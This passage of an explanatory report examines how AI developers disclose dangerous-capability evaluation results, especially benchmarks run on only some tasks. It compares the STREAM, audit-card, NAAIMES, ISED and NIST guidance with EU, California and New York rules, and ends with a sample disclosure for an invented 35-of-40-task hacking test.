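These scores are low, but the companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they chose to disclose, not whether they would follow a standard. The developers also had different strengths. At least one of them partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met 8. Only Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test, but it left out the human scores that the others reported.

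None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The missing information included example questions, full details of how the developer got the best performance from the model, and a statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. That statement matters most for a partial result. In the invented hacking evaluation, readers could see that five missing tasks might reverse the conclusion only because the developer had set a threshold of 75%. Without a threshold or something like it, readers can calculate the range of possible scores but can't tell whether any of them would have changed the conclusion.

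Reed and colleagues also found that a change of format hid progress in a worrying skill. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, asks models to solve problems in laboratory experiments. OpenAI had models pick one answer from several, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which a model has to identify every correct statement, and found that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% in that format. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but its readers would have seen no improvement between the two models. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

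Some omissions would have been easy to fix. Reed and colleagues include the number of questions among the details that developers could copy from a benchmark's original paper, which suggests that some reports omitted even that. They looked at only three reports from a few months of 2025, chosen for their unusual detail, so the results are a poor guide to current practice or to less open companies. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

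### Guidance for other kinds of tests

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. An audit card records who carried out the audit, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The auditors also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators on these nine points, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The overall average was 0.86. The reports scored lowest on how auditors were chosen and paid, with an average of 0.15, and 17 of the 20 gave no information about it. The average for access and resources was 0.35. Practice varied even within one company, with Google's four documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

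An audit card could help explain why tasks are missing, for example because the auditors had two days of access or too little computing power. It is less suited to recording exactly which tasks are missing. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to other standards for the details of a particular kind of test.

The international network NAAIMES gives more specific advice in its July 2026 best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that testers use a few items for first experiments and 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, then calculate the reported score from the unused 20–30%. Testers who follow this advice will often publish a partial result on purpose. With a 40-task benchmark, the score would cover only 8 to 12 tasks.

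This guards against overfitting the setup to the tasks behind the published score, but it leaves very little data. If a model solved 9 of 12 tasks, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more. It also tells testers to document how they assigned items to each set and which settings they tried and discarded. With those records, a reader can tell whether the split was planned in advance or chosen to suit the results.

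Canada's innovation department (ISED), which houses the country's AI safety institute, published a shorter guide for the same network, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It is undated but refers to the NAAIMES document. It recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, report confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and, if an AI model graded the answers, disclose that model's version and prompt. The guide has a long passage on what to withhold but doesn't mention items dropped from a run.

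The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a longer document, NIST AI 800-2, which is voluntary and still a draft. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. NIST's news list has since added a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, open for comment until February 2027, but the list doesn't show a final version of AI 800-2.

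*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's suggestion that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results give a separate result for each task, so a table of 40 tasks with five blank rows would make an omission obvious. The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Outsiders could apply their own grader to the transcripts when they can't get the original grader.

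The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat repeated runs as essential, because a single percentage can't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Missing tasks would also need repeated runs, since running them once later wouldn't show how an inconsistent model usually performs on them.

| Guidance | Status | Excluded items | Grader | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
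| STREAM | Version 1, 2025 | Items run, size of the full test, how the tester chose the subset | Model, process, and agreement with people | Margin of error and number of runs |
| Audit cards | Research proposal, 2025 | Limits on sampling and scope | Left largely to standards for each type of test | Limits on what the results support |
| NAAIMES | Published July 2026 | How the tester split the items, and why | Check against human judgement | Standard errors or intervals |
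| ISED | Undated guide | Not mentioned | Model version, prompt and human checks | Confidence intervals for almost all tests |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Item-level results, as a suggestion | Transcripts, as an emerging practice | Variation between runs and between items |

STREAM is the best starting point for reporting a partial result, even outside chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cyberattacks and AI research would be fairly simple.

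### What laws and company commitments require

None of the main rules expressly requires a developer to explain why it left out particular tasks. They differ in how much of the overall result a developer has to share, and with whom.

| Rule | When it applies | Main duty on test results |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The underlying legal duties began on August 2, 2025, and enforcement a year later | Send regulators "all results of model evaluations" relevant to systemic risks |
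| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Publish "summaries" of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish similar information |
| OpenAI's safety framework (2025) | Company commitment | Publish "the scope of testing performed" |
| Anthropic's safety policy (2025) | Company commitment | Publish "key information", without sensitive details |

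The EU code comes closest to requiring a full set of results. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories have to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored their tests, and include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. As NAAIMES notes, the code requires tests to be reproducible, and nobody can reproduce a score on 35 tasks without knowing which 35 they were. Excluding tasks without explanation would therefore be hard to reconcile with the code. The public may never learn of the exclusion, though, because signatories only have to publish a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

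In California, the duty to publish summaries applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using the most computing power. A summary could easily give 74% without mentioning the five missing tasks. Another clause offers some protection by prohibiting developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer in the hacking example might breach this clause if it announced that the model was below the threshold while knowing that the missing tasks could reverse that conclusion.

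The other clause requires a developer that redacts sensitive material from a published document to describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as security allows. It would apply to a task list with five names blacked out, but probably not to a document that never included the list, because nothing would have been redacted.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule. Its June 2025 bill required developers to keep records with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", which would have had to include the tasks the developers ran. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law.

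McCaslin and colleagues quote reporting commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's "the scope of testing performed" should reasonably include the fact that it ran 35 of 40 tasks, while Anthropic's "key information" lets the company decide what is key. Such promises may be more than voluntary in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can penalize a company for breaking a reporting promise in its framework.

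### A disclosure for 35 of 40 tasks

The invented hacking evaluation shows how little space a good disclosure needs. Suppose the benchmark is called Breach-40 and the developer set its 75% threshold in advance. It could report the result like this:

| Detail | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Result | 26 of 35 tasks solved (74%) |
| Benchmark | Breach-40, version 1.2, which has 40 tasks |
| Model | Final release candidate, with safeguards switched off |
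| Tasks excluded | Numbers 7, 12, 19, 23 and 31 |
| Reason | The target software would not start on our servers, and the authors' own solutions failed there too |
| Date of decision | March 3, before we ran any model on the benchmark |
| Other runs | None with this model |
| Grader | The authors' program, unchanged. Staff read the last attempt at every task and found no grading errors |
| Attempts | Up to ten per task, with one success enough. The first attempt succeeded on 17 of 35 tasks (49%) |
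| Possible score on all 40 tasks | 65% to 77.5% |
| 95% interval for similar tasks | 58% to 86% |
| Conclusion | Inconclusive, because the possible scores include our 75% threshold |

The version number matters because the benchmark's developers may later repair or replace tasks. The task numbers let an outsider with working servers run the missing five. If the benchmark is secret, publishing the task numbers doesn't expose the questions, but the developers can still use them to look up the tasks.

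The date of an exclusion can matter as much as the reason for it. Suppose the developer had excluded only four tasks at first, and the model had solved 27 of the other 36, or exactly 75%, which is enough to reach the threshold. If the developer then noticed that task 31, which the model had solved, was unreliable and dropped it, the score would fall to 26 of 35, or 74%, and the model would appear to be below the threshold. The reason for dropping the task might be good, but readers should know that the developer had already seen the result.

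The range of 65% to 77.5% covers only this benchmark's 40 tasks. The wider interval estimates how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, if the 35 are a random sample of them. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers statistical models that often measure this uncertainty more precisely. It uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks.

To satisfy every STREAM criterion, a report would also need an example task, a human comparison, the prompts and tools, and an explanation of how the tasks relate to real attacks.

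### What disclosure costs

Security is the most serious objection to detailed reporting, since example questions about weapons and working jailbreaks can do harm. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold such details without losing credit if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish its confirmation. That confirmation is meaningful only if the body has enough access and independence. ISED similarly suggests describing how a dangerous dataset was made and checked, perhaps with artificial examples.

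Security is a weak reason to hide the number of missing tasks, since knowing that a developer ran 35 of 40 doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Results for individual tasks are more sensitive. If a table shows that a model reliably solves tasks involving one type of attack but not another, criminals could learn what to use the model for. In that case, the developer could publish the totals and give the table to a regulator.

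Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. Reed and colleagues suggest it may be one reason no report fully explained how the developer got the best performance from its model. A prompt or agent harness can be worth money to a competitor. But the number of tasks, the reason for an exclusion and the date of that decision have little commercial value, even if they are embarrassing.

How much effort disclosure takes depends on whether the developer already has the information. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write these reports under commercial deadlines, often with several teams contributing. When the researchers wrote sample answers to their own criteria, a few sentences were often enough. A developer that had kept proper records and read its transcripts would know every entry in the Breach-40 disclosure or could calculate it in a minute.

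New checks take more work. In one of STREAM's invented examples, three experts check an automated grader on 192 responses. If each expert graded every response at eight minutes apiece, the average in another of the examples, the work would take about 77 hours in total. A leading developer could manage that, but it could be a real burden for a university group. STREAM doesn't require this work, because a tester can get full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why it skipped the check.

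A common format could even save time. In a draft standard for AI documentation, NIST reports that many organizations, especially in industry, told it standardization would reduce the effort and expertise needed to write and read such documents. This is a good argument for a shared template, though companies might still prefer one less demanding than STREAM.

ISED warns that an overly rigid standard could encourage gaming. A developer might fill in every line of a template for an easy benchmark and never run a harder one. Disclosure rules for individual results can't prevent this unless the developer also makes a dated commitment to a list of tests.
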